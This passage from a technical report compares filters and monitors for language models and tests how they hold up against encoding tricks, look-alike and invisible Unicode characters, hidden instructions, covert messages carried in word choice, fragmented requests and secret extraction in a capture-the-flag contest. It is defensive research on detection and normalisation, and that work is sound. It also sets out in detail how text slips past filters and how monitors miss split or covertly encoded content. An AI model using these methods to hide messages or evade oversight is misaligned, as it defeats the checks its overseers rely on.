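Newer specialised filters have caught up with general-purpose models at detecting plain harmful requests. In a 2026 comparison of 33 systems by Waibl and colleagues, the best filters of each type caught similar shares of these requests, and the specialised ones typically ran about five times as fast. General-purpose models still did better on jailbreaks, mainly because they flagged fewer harmless prompts. When the researchers put harmless requests into a jailbreak format, the median specialised filter flagged 50.4% of them and the median general-purpose model flagged 14.2%. An operator who wants to block every jailbreak attempt, whatever it asks for, might not count these as errors. Newer or larger general-purpose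 models rarely caught more attacks than older or smaller ones in the same family, but they usually flagged fewer harmless prompts.

### Stronger filters and the model's internal activity

Using a stronger model as the filter could close the gap, but it costs more and does not guarantee better detection. Kramár and colleagues note that checking everything with a model as capable as the guarded one could double the cost of the service. Of the three models they tried as filters, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the cheapest, missed 55% of attacks in long prompts, the mid-priced Flash missed 6%, and the more capable Pro missed 13%.

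Another option takes less computation because it reuses the guarded model's own processing. As the model processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input, so it can use the information the larger model has extracted without a second model having to process the text. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate filter with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or about 21,000 times as many.

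The probe caught nearly as many jailbreaks as a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The two made different mistakes, so combining them worked better than either alone. In Anthropic's final design, the probe replaces the small first-stage classifier and passes about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, where a weighted average of both scores determines the outcome. The system needs 3.5% of the computing power of the company's earlier pair of filters.

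Google DeepMind has also deployed probes on Gemini, but they still miss disguised requests. When Kramár and colleagues had a model rewrite attacks as stories, their chosen probe missed 42% of them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a separate filter, missed 21%. A probe also requires access to the model's activations, which a company using an outside chat service normally doesn't have. To use a probe on messages about Project Heron, the employer would have to run an open-weight model on its own machines.

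## Re-encoding, and decoding text before it is inspected

Re-encoding, as in the earlier base64 example, changes text in a way the recipient can reverse exactly. The word "Heron" alone becomes "SGVyb24=" in base64 and "Ureba" in ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet. Applying ROT13 again restores the word. A string filter that looks for "Heron" matches neither version.

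Adding both versions to the list would catch only some encoded copies. Base64 turns each group of three characters into four, so the code for a word depends on where in a group the word begins. When the whole Heron record is in base64, the H of "Heron" comes last in its group, so "SGVyb24=" appears nowhere in the result. The employer would need an entry for each of the three possible positions, and three more for lowercase "heron".

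An encoded jailbreak works only if the model can decode it, but encoded data can leak even if the model can't. If an employee pastes the client note into an outside chat service in base64, the card number has left the company.

### Ciphers, transport encodings and disguised letters

Letter ciphers such as ROT13 and Morse code replace each letter with another symbol. Transport encodings such as base64 carry data through systems that accept only certain characters. Email programs use base64 for attachments, and web addresses use URL encoding, which can write "Heron" as "%48%65%72%6F%6E".

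Other methods leave the text readable to a person. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, treats the Latin "o" and the Cyrillic "о" as different characters, though most fonts draw them identically. It also has characters that take up no room on the screen, such as the zero-width space. A writer can also alter the spelling by spacing out the letters, as in "H e r o n", or by using the digits and symbols of leetspeak, as in "H3r0n". Altered spelling is a borderline case of re-encoding because some versions lose information, such as "Hrn", which could be "Heron" or "Huron".

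The table shows the result of applying one method of each kind to the Heron record. The phrase filter looks for "Project Heron", and the card filter uses the earlier regular expression with the Luhn check.

| Method | Altered record | Phrase filter | Card filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROT13 | Cebwrpg Ureba, pneq 4111 1111 1111 1111 | – | Match |
| Base64 | UHJvamVjdCBIZXJvbiwgY2FyZCA0MTEx… | – | – |
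| Look-alike letter | Project Herоn, card 4111 1111 1111 1111 (Cyrillic "о") | – | Match |
| Invisible characters | The record with a zero-width space after every character | – | – |
| Broken-up spelling | P r o j e c t H e r o n, c a r d 4 1 1 1 1 1 1 1… | – | – |

The card filter catches two of the altered records because ROT13 doesn't change digits and the look-alike character replaced only a letter. Unicode also has look-alikes for digits, so the filter could easily miss a card number altered that way.

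Listing every disguised spelling isn't practical. Nemecek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap*, counted the substitutes that Unicode offers for each character in 40 language varieties to measure how much hidden information a text could carry. For English, they found an average of 4.78 bits per character from substitution alone. That corresponds to about 27 forms of each character, so a five-letter word would have roughly 16 million spellings. Many would look odd, since the count includes bold and extra-wide letters, but a person could still read them.

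Whether a character is invisible depends partly on the program that displays it. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) reports that 130 of the 235 Unicode control and formatting characters tested had no visible effect in a terminal, a text document or a spreadsheet file.

### Why classifiers miss some encodings

Re-encoding changes the tokens a classifier filter receives, so it can affect the filter even though the filter doesn't need an exact match. A common English word is often a single token, but replacing one letter with a Cyrillic one splits the word into pieces that rarely appeared in the classifier's training data. A guard model may still recognize the word from the remaining letters and the rest of the sentence. A cipher replaces all the letters, so the guard model has to decode the text before it can classify it.

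Encoded text can pass a guard model either because the guard fails to recover the text's meaning or because it recovers the meaning and still classifies the text as safe. More training on verdicts can correct only the second failure. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried to tell the two failures apart in the guard models Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. They put 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests into 19 encodings, then used a probe trained on plain text to look for signs of harmful content in the guards' activations.

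Neither guard blocked more than 2 of the 100 harmful requests in any true cipher. Both blocked most requests that contained zero-width characters. In about 8 of 100 such requests for Llama Guard and 7 for WildGuard, the probe detected harmful content but the guard let the request through. When the harmful requests were written in full-width letters, a wide form of the Latin alphabet used in East Asian text, Llama Guard blocked 85 and WildGuard blocked none, so a result for one guard may not carry over to another.

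The probe gave no usable results for the ciphers. An early analysis seemed to show that Llama Guard recognised 77% of the harmful requests in one letter cipher and let them all through. But the language model Llama Guard was built from couldn't decode that cipher at all, and the researchers concluded that the probe was reacting to surface features. The simplest explanation for the low blocking rates is that the guards can't read ciphers, but this experiment didn't establish that.

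### Fifteen models and two hundred prompts

In *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, Bassani and Sanchez (2025) ran a broader test at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), covering 13 guard models and two versions of the general-purpose model Mistral 7B prompted to act as filters. Each model classified 100 clearly unsafe prompts and 100 safe ones, first in plain English and then in altered forms. The researchers applied ciphers to the letters of the whole prompt but broke up the spelling of keywords only.

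The table gives results for Llama Guard 3 8B and IBM's Granite Guardian 3 2B. Llama Guard 3 8B accounted for 56% of guard-model downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in early 2025. "Missed" is the false negative rate on unsafe prompts, and "blocked" is the false positive rate on safe ones.

| Form of the prompt | Llama Guard: missed | Llama Guard: blocked | Granite Guardian: missed | Granite Guardian: blocked |
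|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 1% | 0% | 1% | 3% |
| ROT13 | 74% | 3% | 43% | 29% |
| Morse code | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Unicode numbers in place of letters | 71% | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| Leetspeak keywords | 10% | 21% | 0% | 99% |
| Full stops between letters of keywords | 4% | 4% | 0% | 41% |
| Spaces between letters of keywords | 3% | 0% | 0% | 21% |

Granite Guardian blocked every Morse code prompt, safe or unsafe, so its verdict can't have depended on what the prompts meant. Counting only the unsafe prompts would give it a perfect score. The larger Granite Guardian 3 8B let all 200 Morse prompts through, so it also failed to tell safe from unsafe.

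When letters were replaced by their Unicode numbers, Llama Guard blocked a smaller share of unsafe prompts than of safe ones. In ROT13, it blocked 26 unsafe prompts and 3 safe ones, a difference too large to be chance. It may have decoded some of the ROT13 text, or the two sets of prompts may have differed in some other way, such as length.

Bassani and Sanchez think the guards did badly on ciphers because their training data probably contained none. Most available guard models were trained on datasets derived from the same collection of conversations, which is unlikely to contain ciphers. Llama Guard missed far fewer prompts when keywords were broken up but the rest of the sentence was left intact. However, it missed 32% of prompts reworded with euphemisms.

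These figures probably overstate how well the guards work. The unsafe prompts were blatant, and Bassani and Sanchez warn that a guard that detects them may still miss subtler ones. When a prompt counted as missed if any of the three ciphers got it past the guard, 13 of the 15 models missed at least 89% of the unsafe prompts. The other two missed 43% and 50%, but both blocked every safe prompt in Morse code. The test covered only English text and open models of up to about 10 billion parameters, so it doesn't measure how well larger commercial filters work.

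### The need for harmless controls

Without its safe prompts, the JRC study would have ranked Granite Guardian 3 2B among the best filters for Morse code. Many studies of encoded attacks include no safe prompts. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this omission can hide. It studied refusals by four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, but the same reasoning applies to filters. Each model received 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching subjects, both in plain text and with look-alike letters.

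The four models refused between 38% and 95% of harmful requests in plain text. In look-alike letters, they all refused between 91% and 99% of harmful requests, but they differed widely in how many harmless ones they refused. Llama 3.1 8B refused 99% of both. Qwen2.5 7B refused 91% of the harmful requests but only 30% of the harmless ones, so its refusals still depended on the content of the request.

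Part of the effect came from the instructions around the text. Encoded attacks usually come with a template that tells the model about the encoding and asks it to work with the text. When the researchers put unaltered, harmless requests into this template, Llama refused 83% of them, compared with 10% without the template. Qwen refused 12% with the template and 11% without it. The template therefore explained most of the effect for Llama, while the effect for Qwen came mainly from the encoded characters.

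A test without controls can also hide an improvement. Over the later stages of safety training for another model, Tülu 3, refusals of harmful look-alike requests fell from 99% to 94%, which on its own looks like a slight decline. But refusals of harmless ones fell from 79% to 48%, so the model had become considerably better at telling the two apart.

The size of the effect depends on the encoding, so a control in one encoding can't replace a control in another. When requests were written in bold mathematical letters, Llama refused 59% of the harmful ones and 41% of the harmless ones, so it could still distinguish them to some extent.

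Blocking all text in a certain encoding can still be a sensible policy. Few employees have a good reason to send Morse code to a chat service, so a company could forbid it. But blocking base64 would cause trouble for programmers, who often work with it.

### Instructions that a person cannot see

Invisible characters can carry a whole message as well as break up a word. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested whether models would follow instructions written entirely in such characters. Each test asked a trivia question and included a hidden instruction to reply with a word other than the answer. One encoding used two zero-width characters as binary 0 and 1, so a 12-character instruction took 96 invisible characters. The other used Unicode "tags", which are invisible counterparts of the ordinary keyboard characters, and needed only 12 for the same instruction.

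Graves collected 8,308 replies from five models, with and without a tool for running code. The table shows how often each model gave only the hidden answer, across all tests that contained a hidden instruction.

| Model | Without code tool | With code tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
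| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

The tool made such a difference because writing a few lines of code to convert the characters is much easier for a model than recognising the message directly. With the tool and some information about the encoding, GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the instructions encoded in zero-width characters but almost none of those encoded in tags, while Claude Opus 4 followed every instruction encoded in tags.

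These rates overstate the danger from an ordinary web page or document. In three-quarters of the tests with hidden instructions, the system prompt told the model that hidden characters were present, and usually how to decode them. An attacker who controls only a document can't normally change the system prompt. Without such hints, the models followed at most 1.1% of the hidden instructions when they had no tool, and between 0% and 11% when they had one. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for newer ones.

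The experiment matters for filters because an agent that can run code may decode text that a guard model can't, and can also encode a confidential record accurately before sending it out. Invisible characters, by contrast, hide a message only from people, and a program can find them by checking each character's code point.

### Normalisation step by step

Normalisation converts text to a standard form before the filter reads it. Suppose a message contains "Ｈerо​n" with a full-width "Ｈ", a Cyrillic "о" and a zero-width space before the "n". A filter could process it as follows.

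1. It looks for transport encodings such as base64 and decodes any it finds. This word contains none.
2. It applies NFKC, a standard Unicode conversion that replaces special forms of a character with the ordinary one. The full-width "Ｈ" becomes "H". The Cyrillic "о" stays, because Unicode treats it as a letter in its own right and not as a form of the Latin "o".
3. It looks up each remaining character in a table of confusable letters, which changes the Cyrillic "о" to a Latin "o".
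4. It deletes invisible characters, including the zero-width space.
5. It reduces repeated spaces to one and rejoins words that someone has spaced out letter by letter.

The result is "Heron", which an ordinary string filter can match. The order of the steps can vary. For example, the detector in *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) replaces look-alikes first and deletes invisible characters near the end. It also removes accents.

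Normalisation helps with careless users as well as deliberate ones. Nemecek and colleagues report that in April 2025 an education company found unusual narrow spaces in long answers from two OpenAI models, which OpenAI called a side effect of training. If those spaces separated the groups of digits in a card number, the earlier regular expression would miss it, because it allows only ordinary spaces and hyphens. NFKC would turn the narrow spaces into ordinary ones.

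The filter can do all this on a copy and pass the original text to the model. Keeping the original also helps when decoding goes wrong. *Addressing Labelled Data Scarcity* (2026), on finding personal data in web traffic, describes a program that treats a string as base64 only if it has the right form and decodes to mostly printable characters. The program keeps both the original and the decoded text.

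A filter must be selective about what it decodes because many ordinary words are also valid base64. For example, "bird" decodes to "n*" followed by a byte that isn't valid text. Decoding every possible string would fill the message with nonsense.

Developers who train their own classifier should normalise the text it reads in use, but not necessarily the training data. According to *DeBERTa-ConPara*, normalising the training data removes alterations the classifier could learn from, so its final version trains on raw text and normalises text only after training.

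### How much normalisation helps

Each step repairs only one kind of alteration. Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, replaced 20% of the characters with look-alikes in machine-written texts that a detector had recognised. The detector then missed 41% of them. NFKC left the miss rate at 41%, while a table of confusable letters cut it to 2%. Creanga and Dinu don't give a separate sample size for this test, and detecting AI-written text is a different task from detecting forbidden content. But NFKC would also leave a Cyrillic letter in "Heron" unchanged, so its failure doesn't depend on the task.

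Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested nine such detectors on 27,029 original and altered texts from one collection and 17,280 from another. They altered machine writing and, as a harmless control, human writing. One detector, set to flag 1% of unaltered human texts as machine-written, flagged 98% of them when they contained zero-width characters. Removing those characters brought the rate back to 1%. Normalisation can therefore prevent false positives as well as false negatives, for instance when someone pastes text from a web page that contains stray invisible characters.

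*Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) describes an embedding classifier with a step that finds base64, decodes it and marks the result as decoded. The classifier caught 7 of 100 harmful base64 prompts without this step and all 100 with it. The harmless test prompts were ordinary requests in plain text, so the result doesn't show how many harmless base64 prompts the filter would block.

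In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) protected a model that reads computer security logs. Attackers can plant instructions in such logs because the logs record text that outsiders send. The researchers altered 50 records that contained planted instructions or harmful requests, using look-alike letters in 20, base64 in 15, false system-message labels in 10 and zero-width characters in 5. The unprotected model recognised 13 of the 50. A pre-filter using only fixed rules and Unicode normalisation caught all 50 and raised no false alarms on 1,000 harmless log lines.

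This is an encouraging result for a filter that needs very little computation, but Koutidis and colleagues had written its rules to reverse exactly these four alterations. Even for those alterations, a perfect score on 50 records is statistically compatible with a miss rate of up to about 6%. Server logs are also an easy test for false alarms because they seldom mix alphabets, whereas messages in an international company might.

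Larger tests have had similar results. *DecipherGuard* (2025) describes a guard that decodes prompts before classifying them. The guard caught 94% of 18,790 jailbreak prompts, many more than the three ordinary guards it was compared with.

Broken-up spelling is harder to reverse completely. *Baszta* (2026) reports that inserted spaces changed 10.0% of a Polish safety classifier's decisions on 520 prompts, and that normalisation reduced this to 2.4%. Normalisation also reduced the figure from 7.1% to 2.4% for leetspeak and from 5.5% to zero for look-alike letters. A look-alike letter usually has one obvious original, but a "1" in leetspeak may stand for "i", "l" or the digit itself.

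### Nested and unforeseen encodings

A filter that decodes base64 once can still miss text encoded twice. Encoding "SGVyb24=" again gives "U0dWeWIyND0=", and decoding that once only returns "SGVyb24=". *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) recommends decoding repeatedly until nothing changes and checking the text at every level. The scanner it describes caught look-alike and zero-width characters without a decoder but missed base64 and URL encoding, and its developers hadn't tested nested encodings.

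Repeated decoding doesn't work for every encoding. Applying ROT13 twice returns the original text, so a filter that keeps decoding until the text stops changing would never finish if the text contains letters. A filter can instead try all 25 shifts of the alphabet and keep any result that looks like ordinary language. That is quick, but the alphabet can be rearranged in more than 10²⁶ ways, too many to try one by one, and a user can also invent a code and explain it to the model during the conversation. Glukhov and colleagues proved a general limit on filtering for models that can apply reversible transformations.

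A language model can decode some forms that nobody has written a rule for. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Blind, Not Weak*, had the guarded model restate each request in plain words before a guard model checked it. They tested 100 harmful requests in eleven disguises. Five of the disguises were text, including base64, formal logic and program code, and six put the request in an image.

Decoding sharply reduced the success of most disguises, but an attacker needs only one that works. With one of the two models tested, at least one disguise succeeded for 89% of the requests without a guard, 66% with the best guard alone, and 68% with the best combination of guard and decoding. The average success rate of a single disguise against the best guard was no more than 20%, which would make the protection look much better than it is.

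Decoding sometimes made detection worse. The guards blocked 97.4% of harmful requests in plain text and 43.4% of the same requests inside program code. After the model restated the code as prose, the guards blocked only 18% to 27%, probably because the restatement left out some of the harmful content.

When the guard checked the text both before and after decoding, the attacker's success rate fell to between 43% and 69%, depending on the guard. But with most guards, the system then refused 83% to 91% of harmless requests. These requests were designed to look suspicious, and the model refused about a quarter of them even without a guard, so the refusal rate for ordinary users would be lower. Even so, checking more versions of a text gives the filter more chances to flag harmless text by mistake.

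### False alarms on code and other scripts

Program code can contain long base64 strings for images, keys and test data. Decoding them takes time and may produce text that happens to match a rule. If the filter flags base64 itself, it will block many programmers who are doing nothing wrong.

Tables that convert look-alike letters to Latin ones can alter words in other alphabets. The Russian word "сор", which means litter, consists of three Cyrillic letters that the table would change to "cop". A string filter with "cop" on its list would then block a harmless Russian sentence. One remedy is to convert only words that mix alphabets, such as "Herоn" with a Cyrillic "о", but this misses words written entirely in look-alikes. Unicode's security guidelines include a test for mixed scripts, designed to catch deceptive names such as fake web addresses.

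A longer table can cause more false alarms. Shill and Nandi compared a table of 47 pairs with Unicode's full list of confusable characters. The full list removed 98.0% of the substituted characters, compared with 61.8% for the short table, but it increased false alarms on unaltered human text for four of the nine detectors and failed to restore their detection rates. The short table didn't increase false alarms for any detector.

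Deleting invisible characters can also damage ordinary text. Two common zero-width characters control how letters join in Arabic and many South Asian scripts, and one of them also joins symbols to form some emoji. Graves therefore recommends looking for the sequences that hidden messages use. If a filter deletes the characters only from a copy of the text, what the user sees is not damaged, but the filter may still misread words in these scripts.

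### Messages in the choice of words

Normalisation can't remove a message encoded in the choice of ordinary words. If two people agree that "big" means 0 and "large" means 1, a reply containing either word carries one bit. The reply has no strange characters to normalise, and either word is correct.

In *StegoGuard-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) tested a defence against messages hidden in language models' replies. They made three versions of each of 104 replies. They hid a message with invisible Unicode characters in one version, with synonyms in another, and by influencing the model's choice of each token in the third. The third method requires access to the model's probabilities, and all three require the recipient to know the code.

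The defence looked for signs of a hidden message and then cleaned or rewrote the reply. The researchers tried a cautious setting, meant to limit false alarms to about 1%, and a more sensitive one.

| Replies on which the defence acted | Cautious setting |
|---|---|
| Invisible Unicode characters | 104 of 104 |
| Token choice | 51 of 104 |
| Synonyms | 1 of 104 |
| No hidden message | 1 of 104 |

A simple check for suspicious characters found every message encoded in Unicode characters, and deleting those characters destroyed the messages. The same cleaning left intact every message encoded in synonyms or token choices. On the cautious setting, the defence acted on synonym-encoded messages no more often than on clean replies.

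The synonym method is slow, however, because each reply carried only one to four bits. The Heron card number has fifteen free digits and a check digit, so sending it takes about 50 bits, or 13 to 50 replies. Token choice carried one bit per token, so the whole number would fit in one short paragraph.

Rewriting nearly always worked when it was applied. When Dimgba and Williams rewrote every reply, 103 of the 104 synonym messages and all the token-choice messages could no longer be recovered in full. The more sensitive setting stopped 72 of the synonym messages, but it also altered 35 of the 104 clean replies. To stop such messages, an operator therefore has to rewrite a lot of harmless text, some of which may change in meaning.

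## Fragmentation

A filter can miss text that hasn't been encoded or reworded if it never checks all of the text together, as in the earlier example of a card number split between two messages.

Other text may separate the two halves of the number within one message. Many filters read a long document or a streamed reply in sections called windows, and a window may end in the middle of the number. The halves may also be in separate conversations or come from separate accounts, and a filter that checks each conversation by itself never receives both.

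Text can be fragmented without any intent to evade a filter. An employee may paste a long client note in two parts because the chat service limits message length. A filter that reads in windows also splits the text it checks.

### Overlapping windows

Overlapping the windows prevents the filter from missing a string because a window edge splits it. If the longest string the filter looks for has L characters, neighbouring windows must share at least L − 1 characters.

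The Heron card number has 19 characters, counting its spaces, so the overlap should be 18. With windows of 1,000 characters, the first window covers characters 1 to 1,000 and the second starts at character 983. A card number that starts at character 982 ends at character 1,000 and fits in the first window, while one that starts at character 983 fits in the second. With an overlap of only 17, the second window would start at character 984, and a number at characters 983 to 1,001 would fit in neither.

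The same reasoning works for any window length W that is at least L, if each window starts W − L + 1 characters after the one before. The last window that starts at or before the string's first character starts at most W − L characters before it. The string is L characters long, so it ends no later than that window does.

Overlapping the chunks adds very little processing. The filter in the example reads 1,000 characters for every 982 new ones, about 1.8% more than without overlap. For a streamed reply, it keeps the last 18 characters of each chunk and adds them to the start of the next.

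L must be the length of the longest string that the rule accepts. The earlier regular expression allows sixteen digits and up to three separators, so L is 19 characters. A rule that allowed any number of spaces between the digits would have no maximum length, so no fixed overlap would be safe. Classifier filters have a similar problem, since a harmful passage may be one sentence or ten pages long.

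### Other text between the pieces

The calculation assumes an unbroken string. If 500 characters of other text separate the two halves of the card number, the stretch is 518 characters and the overlap would have to be 517. The writer can always make the gap longer than the overlap. The card filter would miss the number even if one window contained both halves, because its regular expression allows only a space or hyphen between groups of digits. If the halves are in different conversations, no window covers both.

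The employer could look for smaller pieces, but a rule that flags any eight digits would also flag dates, phone numbers and invoice numbers. It could instead delete everything except the digits and look for sixteen in a row that pass the Luhn check. This joins the two halves if no other digits lie between them, but it also joins unrelated digits. A message with 40 digits in its dates, prices and phone numbers contains 25 runs of sixteen. If each run independently has a one-in-ten chance of passing, at least one will pass about 93% of the time (1 − 0.9^25).

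Comparing the runs with the company's real card numbers would remove nearly all of these false positives. But a single stray digit between the halves, such as the "2" in "2 pm", would still hide the number.

Keyword combinations handle gaps better because they match regardless of the distance between the words. A classifier that reads the whole message also handles gaps better. Scoring short stretches separately prevents harmless text from diluting a harmful passage, but it makes a classifier more vulnerable to fragmentation because each stretch may look harmless by itself. Probes are less affected because a model's activations at each token also reflect the text before it.

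### The 2024 SaTML contest

*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest at the machine-learning security conference SaTML in which teams tried to protect a secret and then to extract other teams' secrets. Each secret was a random six-character string of letters and digits in the system prompt of GPT-3.5 or Llama 2 70B. A defending team could add written instructions, a filter programmed in Python and a second filter in which a language model edited the reply. The organisers tested whether the model could still answer ordinary questions, and accepted 44 of the 72 defences.

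The attackers broke all 44 defences at least once, though they succeeded in only 5,461 of 137,063 chats (4%). The contest was an adaptive test because attackers could experiment freely with a defence before making scored attempts.

The winning defenders had expected altered text. One team's filter removed the secret in base64 and two similar encodings, and another's removed common transformations of it, including letter-by-letter spellings. All three winning teams also put decoy secrets in the prompt. Successful attackers identified the decoys, then had the model give the real secret one character at a time with other text in between. In a few cases, they took one character per chat. A filter that blocked every reply containing one character of the secret would block almost everything the model writes.

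The filters sometimes helped the attackers, because some defences reacted differently when a reply contained the real secret, which let a team check a guess without using up a scored attempt. Longer conversations succeeded more often. The attacker sent four or more messages in 15% of successful chats and about 6% of unsuccessful ones, though attackers may have continued the chats that were going well.

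Debenedetti and colleagues expect filters to struggle more with longer or vaguer content than with a short, known string. But a short secret is harder to protect in one respect, because an attacker needs to recover only six characters.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) sorts the successful approaches into four classes and proposes a countermeasure for each. Maloyan had won a prize in the contest as an attacker.

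| Approach | Proposed countermeasure |
|---|---|
| Writing the request as program code | Convert the formatting to a standard form |
| Giving characters as numeric codes | Decode the numbers |
| Splitting words into pieces | Join the pieces |
| Presenting the request as legitimate work, such as debugging | Separate the operator's instructions strictly from the user's text |

Three of the countermeasures normalise text, which has no effect on a request that sounds like legitimate work, because the request is already in plain language. To get a verbatim secret past a string filter, though, an attacker would presumably have to combine such a request with another technique.

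In Maloyan's experiment on the contest data, the three layers of defence together reduced the attackers' success rate from about 90% to 15–25%. Joining the pieces works only if the filter checks them together, so this defence would not have stopped a team that extracted one character per chat.

### Reading the question and the answer together

In January 2026 Anthropic reported two weaknesses in its earlier pair of separate input and output filters. Cunningham and colleagues found that users could scatter a harmful question through a long harmless text, such as a computer program, and have the model reassemble it, so the question reached the input filter only in pieces. Users could also have the model write its answer in terms that made sense only when read with the question, as in the earlier example of chemical reagents called "food flavorings".

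The exchange classifier, the single classifier that replaced the pair, checks the request alone, then checks each new batch of the reply together with the request. Reading the two together also helps with scattered questions, because the model often reassembles the pieces when it starts to answer, and the result tends to resemble the ciphers that the classifier has learned to block. Anthropic took an input classifier trained on synthetic examples, as in 2025, and gave it the reply as well, which required no new kind of training.

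Paid testers then looked for ways to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a method as a serious failure of the filters if it worked on at least six questions and produced answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. The table also covers the two-stage systems described earlier, which likewise read the request and reply together.

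| System | Serious failures | Attempts | Computing cost (separate filters = 100) | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system: probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

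The exchange classifier's result is weak evidence on its own. At the older filters' rate, 226,000 attempts would have produced about four serious failures, so the two observed could easily be luck. The three newer systems together had 8 serious failures in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the older rate. That difference is harder to explain by chance, but the comparison isn't exact because Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards before testing the last two systems, and the older filters protected a different model.

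The time the testers needed also suggests an improvement. Against the older filters, they found four methods that answered all eight questions in at least half the normal detail, after an average of 27 hours' work. Against the exchange classifier, they found one such method after 100 hours. They found none against the production system in over 1,700 hours, though they found its one serious failure after only 30. The system's 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of running in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The British and American government AI testing institutes and the research group FAR.AI have also tested versions of these filters.

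### What evasion costs the evader

A model makes more mistakes when it must also reassemble a scattered question and disguise its answer. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but it scored 32.3% and 49% under two approaches that scattered the question and disguised the answer.

Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. One approach therefore left the model with only about 15% of its advantage over guessing, and the other with about half. This loss gives some protection against misuse, because someone who needs expert help gets worse advice. But the large difference between the two approaches suggests that an attacker could find others that reduce accuracy less. Neither approach disguised the reply so that only someone with the question could understand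 it, and how much that would reduce accuracy is unknown.

The loss does little to protect confidential data. Copying a card number takes no scientific reasoning, and the recipient could use the check digit to detect most copying mistakes.

### Requests spread over separate conversations

An exchange classifier still evaluates one conversation at a time. Glukhov and colleagues use the term "mosaic prompts" for requests that a user splits across separate conversations so that the permitted answers add up to something forbidden. A filter can check that each answer is permitted, but it can't determine what the user will combine it with. Isaac Asimov described the same idea before language models existed, writing of robots that were forbidden to harm people but could be made to poison someone if each performed one innocent-looking step.

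*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites a report on real misuse in which people applying for remote jobs under false identities asked a model for help with cover letters and interview questions. Blocking the individual requests would mostly have affected honest applicants, who ask for the same help.

The method is limited in practice because the user has to know which pieces to ask for and how they fit together, though the user could sometimes ask the model how they fit. Glukhov and colleagues point out that a model can supply any text letter by letter, but only to someone who already knows what it says. Someone leaking the Heron record doesn't face this limit, because they already have the whole record and only need to tell the recipient how to join the parts.

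Brown and colleagues tested how much splitting a request helps, using 50 difficult biology questions that safety-trained models usually refuse. When asked directly, GPT-5 gave the correct answer about 1% of the time. The researchers then had a much weaker model, without safeguards, split each question into innocent-looking parts, put these to GPT-5 and combine the answers. This gave the correct answer 45% of the time, or 51% after the weaker model had been trained to split questions better. On questions that a strong model did not refuse, however, splitting gave less accurate results than asking directly.

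### Monitors that remember earlier requests

Filters that read one message at a time do poorly on split requests. Brown and colleagues measured this with AUC, the chance that a filter rates a random harmful text as more suspicious than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks and 0.60 on split requests. Training it on examples of each raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76. The harmless texts were parts of questions on similar subjects that models don't refuse, which made the test hard but realistic.

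A monitor can instead gather evidence from everything a user has sent. The simplest kind reads only the most recent messages, up to about 100, so a user can push earlier ones out by sending harmless messages, the same weakness as in a window with too little overlap. Brown and colleagues therefore kept the 30 most suspicious messages from the user's whole history and had a model judge them together. The AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.79 with the retrained Llama Guard and from 0.71 to 0.86 with the larger Llama 3 70B. Large amounts of harmless filler still caused many more false alarms.

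Reading earlier messages also helps a monitor detect misuse within a single conversation. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor set-ups on conversations in which an AI agent carried out a harmful task step by step. A monitor that read only the current message had an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.96 for one that read everything so far. When each could flag up to 10% of harmless conversations, the first caught 78% of the harmful ones and the second caught 96%.

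That would be far too many false alarms for a company to review. The test may also have been easy, because one language model wrote all the conversations and nobody adapted them to get past the monitors.

The monitors were worse at identifying when a conversation became harmful. Pramod and colleagues checked whether the first flag came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the task. It did in about half of the harmful conversations with the best set-up, but in only 17% with the one that had an AUC of 0.96. Most of the badly timed flags were too early. Some were arguably not mistakes, because the monitor with the 0.96 AUC often flagged the user's request just before the agent acted on it. Other early flags fell on preparatory steps that did no direct harm.

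When told to judge the agent's actions, most of the models tested as monitors also flagged 28% to 48% of conversations in which the agent declined the first harmful step. An operator looking for persistent attackers might want to know about these requests, but if each flag blocks the conversation, it interrupts users after the danger has passed.

### Accounts, anonymity and privacy

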